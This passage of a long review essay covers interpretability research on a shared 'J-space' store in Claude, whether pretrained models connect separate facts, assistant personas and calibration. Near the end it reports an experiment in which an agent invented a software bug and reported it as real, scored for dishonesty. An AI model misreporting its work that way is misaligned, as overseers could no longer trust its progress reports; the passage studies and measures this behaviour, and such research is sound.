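### Does the J-space connect isolated modules?

Global workspace theory makes a claim about the specialists as well as the store they share, and the evidence from Claude about the specialists is much weaker. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't show that the rest of the model's processing consists of encapsulated modules. Parts of the model doing work that doesn't need the J-space can still exchange information through the other 90 percent or more of the residual stream's activity. Dehaene and Naccache go beyond this evidence when they write that a distinction between encapsulated modules and a workspace appears with training.

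Butlin and his co-authors distinguish three claims that the term "global workspace" can mean. The weakest is that a model has a privileged set of representations, which it can report and use flexibly in reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, and that shared mechanisms control what enters the stream and what effects its contents have. The strongest is that the stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts the same information to all of them.

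They find strong evidence for the privileged set and some signs of a stream, such as earlier contents leading to later ones in the arithmetic example. But representations useful for arithmetic and for creative writing might become available by different mechanisms and have little influence on each other. Knowing how information enters the J-space would help settle this, but nobody has explained it yet.

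One suggestion is that a language model may consist of many circuits that vary in sophistication and in how connected they are. If so, it is unclear what the strongest claim, that information is broadcast to every module, would mean. The circuits and neurons found so far fit this description better than they fit one of sealed processors. Information can still be widely shared without sealed modules, so the lack of evidence for them weakens the comparison with the brain more than it weakens the case for shared access.

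The J-space is probably only an approximation. It has one vector per token, but tokens include punctuation and fragments of words, and many concepts need several tokens. The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so it would list "dog", "bites" and "man" whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. A better method might find a larger store, or one with different limits.

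### Using a message or passing it on

A part of the model that receives a message may combine it with its own knowledge, or it may just pass on an answer that another part computed. Only the first case fits the idea of specialised modules that use shared information. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, designed a test to distinguish the two cases.

Their example involves two modules. One knows who holds each object, and the other knows where each person is. The question is where the football is. In the original case, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second case, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The experimenters run the model on the original case, but replace the first module's message with its message from the second case. There are three possible answers:

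- "Room", if the second module ignores the new message.
- "Kitchen", if the message already contains the answer and the second module passes it on.
- "Hospital", if the message says "Bill" and the second module looks up where Bill is in the original case.

He and Wu applied the test to AFGW, a small language model with 6.9 million parameters that they built from four modules that can communicate only through a workspace. The modules learned what to send and how to use what they received from training supervised only on the final answers. Four versions of the model correctly answered 98 percent of new questions that needed both kinds of fact. Switching off the workspace lowered this by 69 to 78 percentage points.

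After He and Wu replaced the message, the models gave the "hospital" type of answer in 97 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent before. The message worked by changing which record the second module looked up. When they kept the new message but restored the module's original query to its memory, the original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases.

A workspace doesn't guarantee this division of labour. Two other models differed only in their training data, and both failed without the workspace, but one used it to pass on answers and the other to combine information. In a third design, where a single module could read all the facts, cutting off the broadcast hardly mattered, and 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still right.

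Removing a channel can also make it seem less used than it is, as happened with the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small. He and Wu gave two models a second route between the modules. With the workspace switched off, these models got only 22 and 6 fewer of 512 answers right. But replacing a message changed 76 and 134 answers to the "hospital" type, while random noise of the same size changed only 3 and 2. The tasks that survived the removal of J-space content may likewise have relied on it until another route took over.

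He and Wu built their own model because intervening on a supposed workspace in a large pretrained model leaves other pathways open. This is a fair criticism of the J-space experiments, though Gurnee and colleagues blocked one such pathway by holding the J-space content fixed. The France experiment also partly resembles the three-way test, since the model would answer "Paris" if the swap had no effect and "Beijing" if it looked up the capital of China. A "China" vector averaged over unrelated texts can't contain an answer that an earlier part computed for this question, but it could carry several facts about China, from which later parts only have to select.

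Experimenters can also run the test on ordinary transformers if they know where one part reads from another. He and Wu tried it on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, which had to produce a name and later look it up in a table of codes. Replacing the representation of the name raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. This is a modest result for a connection chosen in advance. Nobody in these studies has applied the three-way test to the J-space.

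### Claude and other models

Gurnee and colleagues got their main results from post-trained Claude models, mostly Sonnet 4.5, and repeated the most important ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Nanda reports that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model, so the store isn't unique to one company's models. He is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a store like this, but he is less sure of the details of its structure, which may have other explanations or differ between models.

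The most relevant evidence for pretrained models is Anthropic's comparison of a post-trained model with its base version. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the J-space was already present and in use in the base model, so training a model to predict the next token is enough to produce it. They don't know when in pretraining it appears, whether gradually or suddenly, or how it changes with model size. Nanda found that as few as ten texts of 128 tokens each are enough to make the lens work well, so checking other base models would take little compute.

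## Does a pretrained model connect the separate things it has learned?

Many parts of a model can use information in a shared store, but the model first has to retrieve that information from its weights. To connect what it has learned, the model must also combine the things it retrieves, as with the bus route and the closed bridge.

A language model could fail to connect two facts for at least three reasons. Its weights may store them separately, in incompatible forms. It may retrieve one fact so late that too few layers remain to look up the other. Or its training may never have rewarded connecting them, so it never learned to. Isolated modules would be one kind of separate storage, but the other two failures could happen without them.

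Many of the tests use fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples, to teach a model invented facts that cannot have appeared in its pretraining data. But the model may not store these facts the way it stores what it learned from trillions of tokens of text.

### A fact learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned the base versions of GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. When the description always came before the name in training, the largest model produced the right name from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. For facts that had the name first in training, its accuracy was 50.0 percent in the trained order and 0.0 percent in reverse.

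To look for a link too weak to produce the right answer, Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 fine-tuned models, and in 11 of them the right name was, if anything, slightly less probable. Larger models and more data didn't help. Neither did including other facts in both orders, which could have taught the models that such sentences are reversible.

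Models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. When they have learned the statement in training, the weights seem to lack the link in one direction altogether, which is different from containing a link that is isolated from the rest of the model.

Berglund and colleagues sketch a possible explanation based on how training works. When the model reads "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is" and has to predict "Uriah", training adjusts the weights so that the title leads to the name. This may change what the model retrieves when it reads the title. But no step requires it to predict the title from the name, so what it retrieves when it reads "Uriah Hawthorne" may not change.

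Later results also suggest that the reversal curse occurs because training doesn't require models to learn the connection in both directions, rather than because of a fixed limit of the network. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model pretrained to fill in blanks, reached about 80 percent on a reversal test where Llama got 0 percent. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on both ordinary text and text with its words in reverse order, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

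Ordinary pretraining data states many facts in both orders, which hides the problem for well-known facts. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the problem still appears after training on trillions of tokens, because a few facts are very common and most are rare. In tests on 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Pfeiffer's son. Post-training might have made GPT-4 less likely to answer questions about private individuals, so Berglund and colleagues also tested the pretrained Llama-1 models, which showed the same asymmetry. These models are old now, and nobody knows exactly which sentences they were trained on.

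### Combining two facts without writing the steps

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 married couples and gave one partner in each a birthplace. For example, they might teach a model in one document that Russ is married to Hay, and in another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is then "Where was Russ's spouse born?"

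The experimenters fine-tuned four post-trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The training data included the single facts about every couple, but two-hop questions and answers about only 450 couples. For the remaining 243, the models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two models whose probabilities could be examined, the right city was hardly more probable than another couple's city.

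Too few remaining layers could explain some of this. Suppose the model looks up spouses in layer 20 and birthplaces in layer 10. By the time it has retrieved "Hay", layer 10 has already run. But if the positions were random, about half the pairs would be in a workable order, and accuracy should be around 50 percent. To avoid this problem, the experimenters trained Llama 3 on the spouses using only its first dozen or so layers, and on the birthplaces using only the next dozen. Accuracy stayed at chance. The procedure also weakened the model's recall of the single facts, so the test is imperfect, but it is good evidence that layer order was not the main obstacle.

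The result depended heavily on how the model had learned the two facts:

| Where Llama 3 8B got the two facts | Two-hop accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, in separate documents | chance |
| Fine-tuning, in separate documents, with the layers in the right order | chance |
| Fine-tuning, in the same document | above chance |
| The prompt | above chance |
| One from fine-tuning and one from pretraining | about 20% |

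Success with facts from the same document is weak evidence of reasoning, because the model could have learned a direct link from "Russ" to "Showing". The last row is much stronger evidence. The experimenters taught the model, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. No document could have contained the answer. The model knew the real-world fact in about 65 percent of cases, so it combined the two facts in roughly three out of ten cases where it could have.

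Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model represents "Hay" in one form when it is the answer to a lookup but needs a different form to start the next lookup, so its knowledge would be stored in forms that don't fit together. Writing "Hay" down solves this problem because the model then reads the name as ordinary input. But it would also help if the model had too few layers for both lookups, so success with written steps doesn't identify the cause. The suggestion also doesn't explain why one fact from pretraining makes such a difference. Perhaps "Scala" appears in so many contexts during pretraining that its two forms come to match, while a few dozen sentences about an invented name are too few for this to happen.

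Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models combine real facts internally, but not reliably. As Balesni and colleagues report, Lindsey and colleagues found two-hop circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku alongside shortcuts that skip the intermediate step, and another group attributed much, but not all, of the success on two-hop questions to memorised answers. The swaps of "spider" for "ant" in later Claude models also show them using an intermediate concept. However, models can fail on questions about real facts for lack of layers too. In a 2024 study, models often identified the intermediate person or thing correctly, but later layers didn't use it.

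### Many partial rules for one calculation

A skill can be fragmented in the same way as knowledge. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines whether language models do arithmetic by following a general procedure, as a child does in column subtraction, or by recalling memorised answers. The researchers gave short calculations such as "226 − 68 =" to four models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J) without fine-tuning them on arithmetic.

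Nikankin and colleagues found neither. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 of the MLP neurons in each later layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to achieve most of the model's performance on one operation. Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose another neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8. Together, the two would raise the scores of 158, 168 and 178 the most, and further rules would be needed to single out 158. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

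They could assign 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. Accuracy started at 95 percent. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered it by an average of 29 points on calculations to which the rule applied, and by less on other calculations. Removing the neurons for several rules that applied to the same calculation lowered accuracy far more. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer was enough to bring it close to zero.

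The rules developed gradually during Pythia's pretraining and were already the main mechanism at the earliest stage where the model was good at arithmetic. There was no sign that a general procedure had come first or was replacing them.

This is strong evidence that these models lack a unified method for arithmetic, but the rules aren't isolated. Each adds a little to the same set of scores, and the model gets the right answer only from the total. Some neurons respond to just one of the two numbers and produce information for later layers instead of favouring particular answers. When the model made a mistake, it had no fewer relevant rules than usual, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker.

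The finding may also depend on how these models receive numbers. They read "226" as a single token, while column subtraction requires separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models reading one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently. Their list of rules also came from patterns that people could recognise, so it could miss a more general but unfamiliar method.

### Fractured representations

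In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that ordinary training generally produces this kind of fragmentation. They call the result a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network has several separate mechanisms for what should be one concept, such as counting, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another. Ideally, a network would have one mechanism for each concept, use it wherever the concept applies, and keep it separate from the others.

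Their direct evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose which pictures to "breed" from, without a fixed goal. The researchers then used the usual training method, adjusting the weights to reduce the error, to teach a second network with the same architecture to reproduce the skull.

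The two pictures look the same. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, the two halves become symmetrical only at the output layer, and changing a weight distorts the skull in meaningless ways. Looking only at single neurons can make a network seem disordered when it isn't, as with the rotated layer, so Kumar and colleagues also examined other directions, and the difference remained.

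These networks never processed text, and each learned only one picture. A language model has to use counting in millions of different sentences, which might favour a single mechanism for it. Kumar and colleagues accept that more varied data could unify a fractured representation, but suggest that it could also add more fragments. They point out that pretraining presents arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so a model may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before it has a general method.

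Their evidence from language models is only behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese in all three. GPT-4 gets both right, which could mean that it has one method for counting or that its separate methods cover more cases. In another example, GPT-4o could replace certain numbers in a list but not the corresponding words in a sentence. The researchers call these the same task, but a new word also has to fit the sentence's grammar, and the model's wrong answers suggest this was part of the difficulty.

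If the hypothesis is right, it is evidence against describing a model as a collection of isolated modules. The model would fail to connect its copies of the same concept, but its unrelated concepts would also interfere with each other, so they would not be isolated. On this view, the remedy would be more modularity, since one module for counting could serve every subject.

### Maps of places and dates

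The best evidence for connection in purely pretrained models concerns geography and history. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave the base versions of Llama 2 the names of nearly 40,000 places, including cities, lakes and buildings, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear map, which estimates latitude and longitude as weighted sums of these activations, and tested it on places not used in the fitting.

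In the 70-billion-parameter model, the map accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the coordinates (R² = 0.911). Similar maps gave an R² of 0.835 for the years in which historical figures died and 0.885 for the release dates of songs, films and books. For places within New York City, R² was only 0.359. More flexible, nonlinear maps were hardly better, so the model represents most of this information linearly.

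The map could have added knowledge that the model lacks. If the model represented only which country a place is in, the fitting procedure could still have attached each country to its position on the globe. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore fitted maps with one country left out, then used them to locate places in that country. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places whose estimated positions were closer to its true location than its own estimate was, so random guessing would score 0.5. In the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 with the country included to 0.164 with it left out, which is still much better than random.

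The estimates for a missing country were usually in the right direction but at the wrong distance. The model seems to have its own layout, which the linear map converts into degrees. Linear maps fitted to one type of place also worked on another with a moderate loss of accuracy, so the model doesn't keep separate geographies for cities and landmarks.

Few texts state coordinates, so the model must have assembled much of this layout from many separate mentions. This may not take much reasoning, because texts tend to mention nearby places together. The fact that researchers can read the layout from the model also doesn't show that the model uses it. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons that track location or date. In Llama 2 7B, they fixed one of the date neurons at different values while the model completed phrases like "was written in 19". This changed the decade that the model predicted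 for a song, a film and a book. The evidence that the model uses what it has learned is therefore better for dates than for places, but it doesn't show that the model can reason with either, for example to work out which of two cities a traveller would reach first.

### Inferring a city from its distances

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests whether a model can infer a fact that no single document contains. The experimenters fine-tuned chat versions of GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance or direction between known cities and an unknown place, such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single statement revealed the place's identity. Together, the statements implied that City 50337 was Paris.

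The models named the city correctly 56 percent of the time. They could also answer questions about its country and food, although the fine-tuning data contained nothing about either. When the experimenters instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. So the fine-tuned models probably identified the city during training, rather than recalling the distances and working it out when asked.

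In another test, models saw the results of individual coin flips and had to learn how biased each coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 percent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. Using the probability each model gave to a bias of 80 percent, the experimenters could tell which coin it had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 cases for GPT-4. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where they compared the two, but both did poorly on some tasks.

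A difference in training data can explain why these results don't contradict the reversal curse. A model can predict hundreds of distances from City 50337 well by treating it as Paris and using what it already knows about Paris, so training directly reinforces that connection. But linking the composer's name back to the title doesn't help a model learn who composed "Abyssal Melodies".

### Connecting new knowledge to old

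The hidden-city and two-hop experiments are more alike than their headline results suggest, because the food question about City 50337 is itself a two-hop question. To answer it, the model had to connect a newly learned place with what it already knew about a country. The model that learned a person's favourite programming language had to connect that fact with what it already knew about Scala. Both models succeeded some of the time.

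Two pieces of new knowledge are much harder to combine. In *Connecting the Dots*, models learned simple functions, such as x + 14, from individual input-output pairs. They could often write down a function's definition, and they could find the input for a given output, even though their training on these functions only covered finding outputs from inputs. Pretraining had presumably taught them how to invert such functions. But when applying one new function to the output of another, they did only 6 percentage points better than the baseline, although they had been trained to combine other functions this way. This resembles the failure with Russ and Hay.

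Fine-tuning thus seems able to attach a new name to something the model already knows, which lets the model use the connections it made in pretraining. It doesn't reliably connect new things to each other. If this explanation is right, tests that use only invented facts will underestimate how well a pretrained model connects what it learned in pretraining. The explanation comes from comparing separate experiments on post-trained models, and nobody has yet tested it directly on a base model.

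### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

Connected knowledge of a subject would ideally include a world model, which is a consistent account of the situation that explains the observations and applies to new questions. Good predictions don't prove that a language model has one. Kepler could predict the paths of planets from geometric patterns, but Newton's laws also explained the forces behind those paths and applied to other kinds of motion.

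Earlier work by Keyon Vafa and others in 2024 tested models on a single task, and Kumar and colleagues cite it as evidence that learned world models are often incoherent and fragile. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead tested how a model adapts to new tasks. For a board game, their procedure works as follows:

1. Give every possible position on the board a random label, 0 or 1.
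2. Fine-tune the model on a few sequences of moves, each with the label of the position it leads to.
3. Collect the model's labels for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, and calculate two scores.

respecting state = probability of the same label, given the same position

distinguishing state = 1 − probability of the same label, given different positions

A model that tracks the board should give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same position, and should not consistently give the same label to sequences that lead to different positions. The second requirement needs its own score because a model that always answers 1 would get a perfect score for respecting state.

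In the board game Othello, models tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next rather than the whole position. Two different positions can allow the same moves, and the difference between them doesn't matter for predicting a legal move. Earlier researchers had read the position from the activity of a model trained on Othello moves. Both findings can be true, because a model may represent information without relying on it when it learns something new. Llama 2 may represent its maps in the same way.

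Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on simulated orbits. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives from the masses and distances. The forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law that changed with the sample of solar systems. They concluded that the model had learned piecemeal rules.

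The simulation left out the attraction between planets, so each planet repeats a simple path around its sun. Kepler's geometry is enough to predict that path, so the model could fit the training data without representing forces. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether a network can discover Newton's law, but a good demonstration that a network can predict accurately without discovering it. Scale alone doesn't seem to change the result. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that a representation of forces failed to emerge even in a transformer the size of GPT-2 trained on up to 20 billion tokens, and that the reason was still unclear.

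These transformers learned only from moves or coordinates. A language model's training text contains Newton's laws, worked problems and arguments about them, so predicting it rewards many more connections than predicting orbits does. But it rewards them unevenly, and a model can predict most text well without connecting facts that few writers have put together. Such gaps can matter later. Models that scored better on Vafa and colleagues' test also learned new tasks better when those tasks depended on the world model.

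## Does a pretrained model have a point of view?

Connected knowledge alone would not give a pretrained model a point of view. A base model is usually seen as able to continue a text in almost any voice without having one of its own.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) sets out this view for chatbots made from a base model and a prompt. The prompt describes a helpful assistant and gives a few lines of sample dialogue. The model continues this script as it would any other text, so the assistant is a character in that script. As the conversation grows, it can outweigh the original description, and the character may change. A user who writes like someone in a love triangle may get replies from a rejected lover, because the training data contains many such stories.

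The text so far rarely settles exactly who is speaking, so Shanahan and colleagues describe the chatbot as maintaining many possible characters at once. One can write this as a sum over possible authors:

p(next words | text) = Σ p(author | text) × p(next words | author, text)

Suppose the opening of an anonymous post about vitamins suggests a 0.7 probability that a nurse wrote it and 0.3 that a supplement seller did. The next sentence recommends a particular brand, and a nurse would write that sentence with probability 0.01 and a seller with probability 0.04. Once that sentence is in the text, the seller's probability rises to 0.012 / (0.007 + 0.012), or 0.63, and the rest of the post will probably read more like an advertisement. The formula describes only the model's behaviour. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network represents characters explicitly.

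They illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one every time.

Shanahan and colleagues give no counts for this, though anyone can try it. The game also tests whether a player has committed to a secret rather than whether they have a point of view. A person could improvise their answers in twenty questions and still have settled opinions about politics or cruelty.

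They conclude that there is no "true authentic voice of the base LLM". Users who coax a chatbot into making threats show that the model can produce a threatening character, not that it has a hidden agenda. This seems right about the characters, but the probabilities in the formula don't belong to any of them. They reflect what the model has learned about the world and about who writes what, and the model uses them whichever character is speaking. So a model could lack a voice of its own and still have some information that applies across all its voices.

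### Assistants as selected characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends this account to post-trained models. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Some of its evidence comes from other researchers, who found a direction in the activity of post-trained models that tracks how closely the current character resembles the Assistant. The same direction exists in the base versions, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

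One of their own tests checks whether a model's preferences appear outside the Assistant's lines. The model continues a text in which a user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Heads means finding the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had strongly preferred in earlier tests. Tails means writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply, one of its least preferred tasks. The text breaks off just before the result, and Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. The same bias appeared across 50 versions of the text, which combined five preferred tasks with five disliked ones. The base version typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50 percent.

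The text breaks off while the user is speaking, so the Assistant's preferences evidently influence what the model writes for the user. This is some evidence that post-training creates a point of view that persists when the model switches speakers.

The base model's result is harder to interpret. Fifty percent is the correct forecast for a fair coin, so a base model with strong preferences would also give that answer, as long as its preferences didn't distort its predictions. Also, the tasks were ones the post-trained model liked or disliked, and the base model might have had different preferences.

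Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on what, besides the Assistant character, might drive an assistant's behaviour. At one extreme, the underlying model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. On an intermediate view, a simple mechanism might switch between characters in a way that serves a goal none of them has, such as keeping the user engaged. Researchers usually put base models at the operating-system end. Marks and colleagues leave aside the view that even a base model is an agent that makes predictions for its own ends.

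One commenter in the forum discussion of *the persona selection model* argues that reinforcement learning increasingly breaks down the distinction between the Assistant and the model, because it makes the model quite different from a text predictor. If so, we will be able to infer less and less about a base model from a point of view found in its heavily post-trained version.

### The same message before and after post-training

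*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes the most direct comparison between a post-trained Claude model and its base version. Gurnee and colleagues examined both with the J-lens, which lists the words that a model's activity makes it more likely to say.

In one prompt, a user says they took 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. While the post-trained model was still processing this sentence, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose was a standard 1,000 milligrams, the lens showed "safely", "safe" and "maximum". In the base model, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

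In nine other prompts, the user mentioned a recent death in passing while asking for practical help, such as with preserving a relative's letters. Both models offered condolences, and when they did, words such as "sorry" and "grief" were at the top of the lens's list. These words were already near the top during the user's message, more so in the post-trained model than in the base model.

The base model can therefore produce the sympathetic reaction, but it mostly does so when the Assistant's turn comes. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the models differ because a base model has to predict the user's next words, and the user's own concerns are the best guide to them. A post-trained model no longer has to predict those words, so it can use the same activity to prepare the Assistant's response. On this explanation, the base model takes on the perspective of whoever is speaking, while the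 post-trained model keeps the Assistant's perspective even when someone else speaks. But the researchers tested only a few small sets of prompts, and the base model could have represented the overdose in a form that the lens doesn't show.

### Objections to the model's own output

A point of view should also apply to the model's own output. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in three ways.

The first test prompted the post-trained model to play 40 characters, including a demon and a poet. The words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the lens just before its reply. They did not when the model played the default Assistant, and they never ranked high in the base model on the same texts.

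In another test, the researchers began the model's answer for it, choosing an option it had previously rejected, for example in a choice between animal welfare and low food prices. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly inside the post-trained model, and much less in the base model. In 88 percent of cases, the post-trained model still went on to argue for the option it had been given, so the objection stayed internal.

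In both models, words such as "false" and "despite" also appeared when the prepared answer contained a factual error, such as the wrong capital city. A base model evidently compares a statement with what it has learned, which is a kind of assessment. It mostly lacks objections based on the Assistant's preferences, but those preferences may never have been its own.

In the last test, both models were asked to copy a sentence without thinking about a particular thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both copied the sentence perfectly, but the forbidden concept appeared in the lens in nearly every trial. The table shows how often words about failure also appeared, across 40 concepts.

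| Word in the lens | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| A word beginning with "fail" | 17% | 93% |
| "damn" | 30% | 82% |

None of these words appeared in either model when the instruction was to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret them as an assessment of the Assistant's own thinking, but say this is more speculative than their other conclusions. The words might be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure. Suppression almost never succeeded in this test, so there were hardly any successful trials for comparison. The base model's rates were lower but not zero, so pretraining may already produce a weak version of the effect.

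These comparisons only show which words appear, not whether the model's behaviour depends on them. An experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5 provides some causal evidence. The researchers interrupted the model during various tasks with a question about its principles, and trained it only on written reflections that answered the question. They then tested it, without any interruption, on 27 cases in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. Removing 176 related words from the J-space raised the score to 0.22.

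Training a model on what it would say if asked can therefore change the assessments it makes when nobody asks. Post-training may give a model the Assistant's point of view in a similar way, since it mostly trains the model on what the Assistant says.

### Knowing which answers are likely to be right

A model without a standpoint could still have information about its own reliability. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70 percent of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 70 percent. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compute:

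calibration error = Σ (group's share of answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a model gives all its answers a probability of 0.7 and gets 60 percent of them right, the error is 0.1.

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) found that the probabilities the early pretrained models T5, BART and GPT-2 gave to their answers were not well calibrated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported much better results from models with up to 52 billion parameters, nearly all without post-training. When the prompt listed the possible answers with letters, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt, but got significantly worse when one option was "none of the above".

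Post-training tends to worsen calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six models on multiple-choice exam questions.

| Model | Base: accuracy | Base: calibration error | Post-trained: accuracy | Post-trained: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 0.07 | 69% | 0.17 |
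| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 0.06 | 79% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 0.04 | 73% | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 0.04 | 83% | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 0.06 | 58% | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 0.10 | 74% | 0.25 |

The post-trained models answered more questions correctly but were much worse at indicating which answers to trust. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing. Kadavath and colleagues found that one uniform adjustment to a post-trained model's probabilities made it fairly well calibrated again on several tests, so the information about which answers to trust isn't necessarily lost.

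A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed each model the four options one at a time and asked whether that option was correct. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had a calibration error of only 0.02. But a model that gave every option a 25 percent chance of being correct would have an error of zero, because one option in four is right.

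The problem shows in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Always giving 25 percent scores 0.1875, and Gemma 3 4B scored 0.188, so its answers contained almost no information about which option was right. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a similar calibration error, 0.03, but a much better Brier score of 0.099, because its answers distinguished many of the right options from the wrong ones.

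Base models were also much worse at putting their confidence into words. When they had to state a percentage, their average calibration error was about 0.39, compared with 0.10 when the researchers used the probability of the word "true". A model that has information about its own reliability may not be able to report it. Pretraining does little to teach a base model to do so, since few texts follow an answer with an accurate estimate of the author's reliability.

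### Confidence in a meaning

Multiple-choice answers are single letters, so calibration on them could come from predicting one token well. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested longer answers. They asked a model the same question many times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated by this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence.

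Their explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose a model gives 70 percent of its probability to its favourite meaning on a set of questions, but that meaning is right only 60 percent of the time. The part of the loss that depends on this choice is:

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

Lowering the confidence to 0.6 reduces the loss to about 0.673. Training should find an improvement like this if it is easy to learn. But the model chooses one token at a time, so to make the adjustment before it starts to answer, it must estimate how likely its answer is to have each meaning.

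This predicts that calibration will fail when a model can't foresee its answer, as when it first has to reason in writing, and that calibration may not survive post-training that rewards something other than accurate prediction. In the experiments, only base models that answered directly were reliably calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues have proved that a model is calibrated exactly when it has no improvement of this kind left to make. They have only partial proofs that training finds these improvements and that models can implement them easily.

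If the explanation is right, a base model has information about its whole answer before it writes the first word. That counts against the idea that the model consists of separate parts that each influence the next token without any overall estimate. But a model could have this information without having a point of view, because the same training would calibrate it to any author. For example, if the prompt is a weak pupil's homework, a good prediction includes the pupil's mistakes.

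A base model may be more stable than an assistant when a question is reworded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on such questions and found that the chat version's answers depended more on the wording. The base version was already well calibrated on each wording separately.

### Does the model recognise its own answers?

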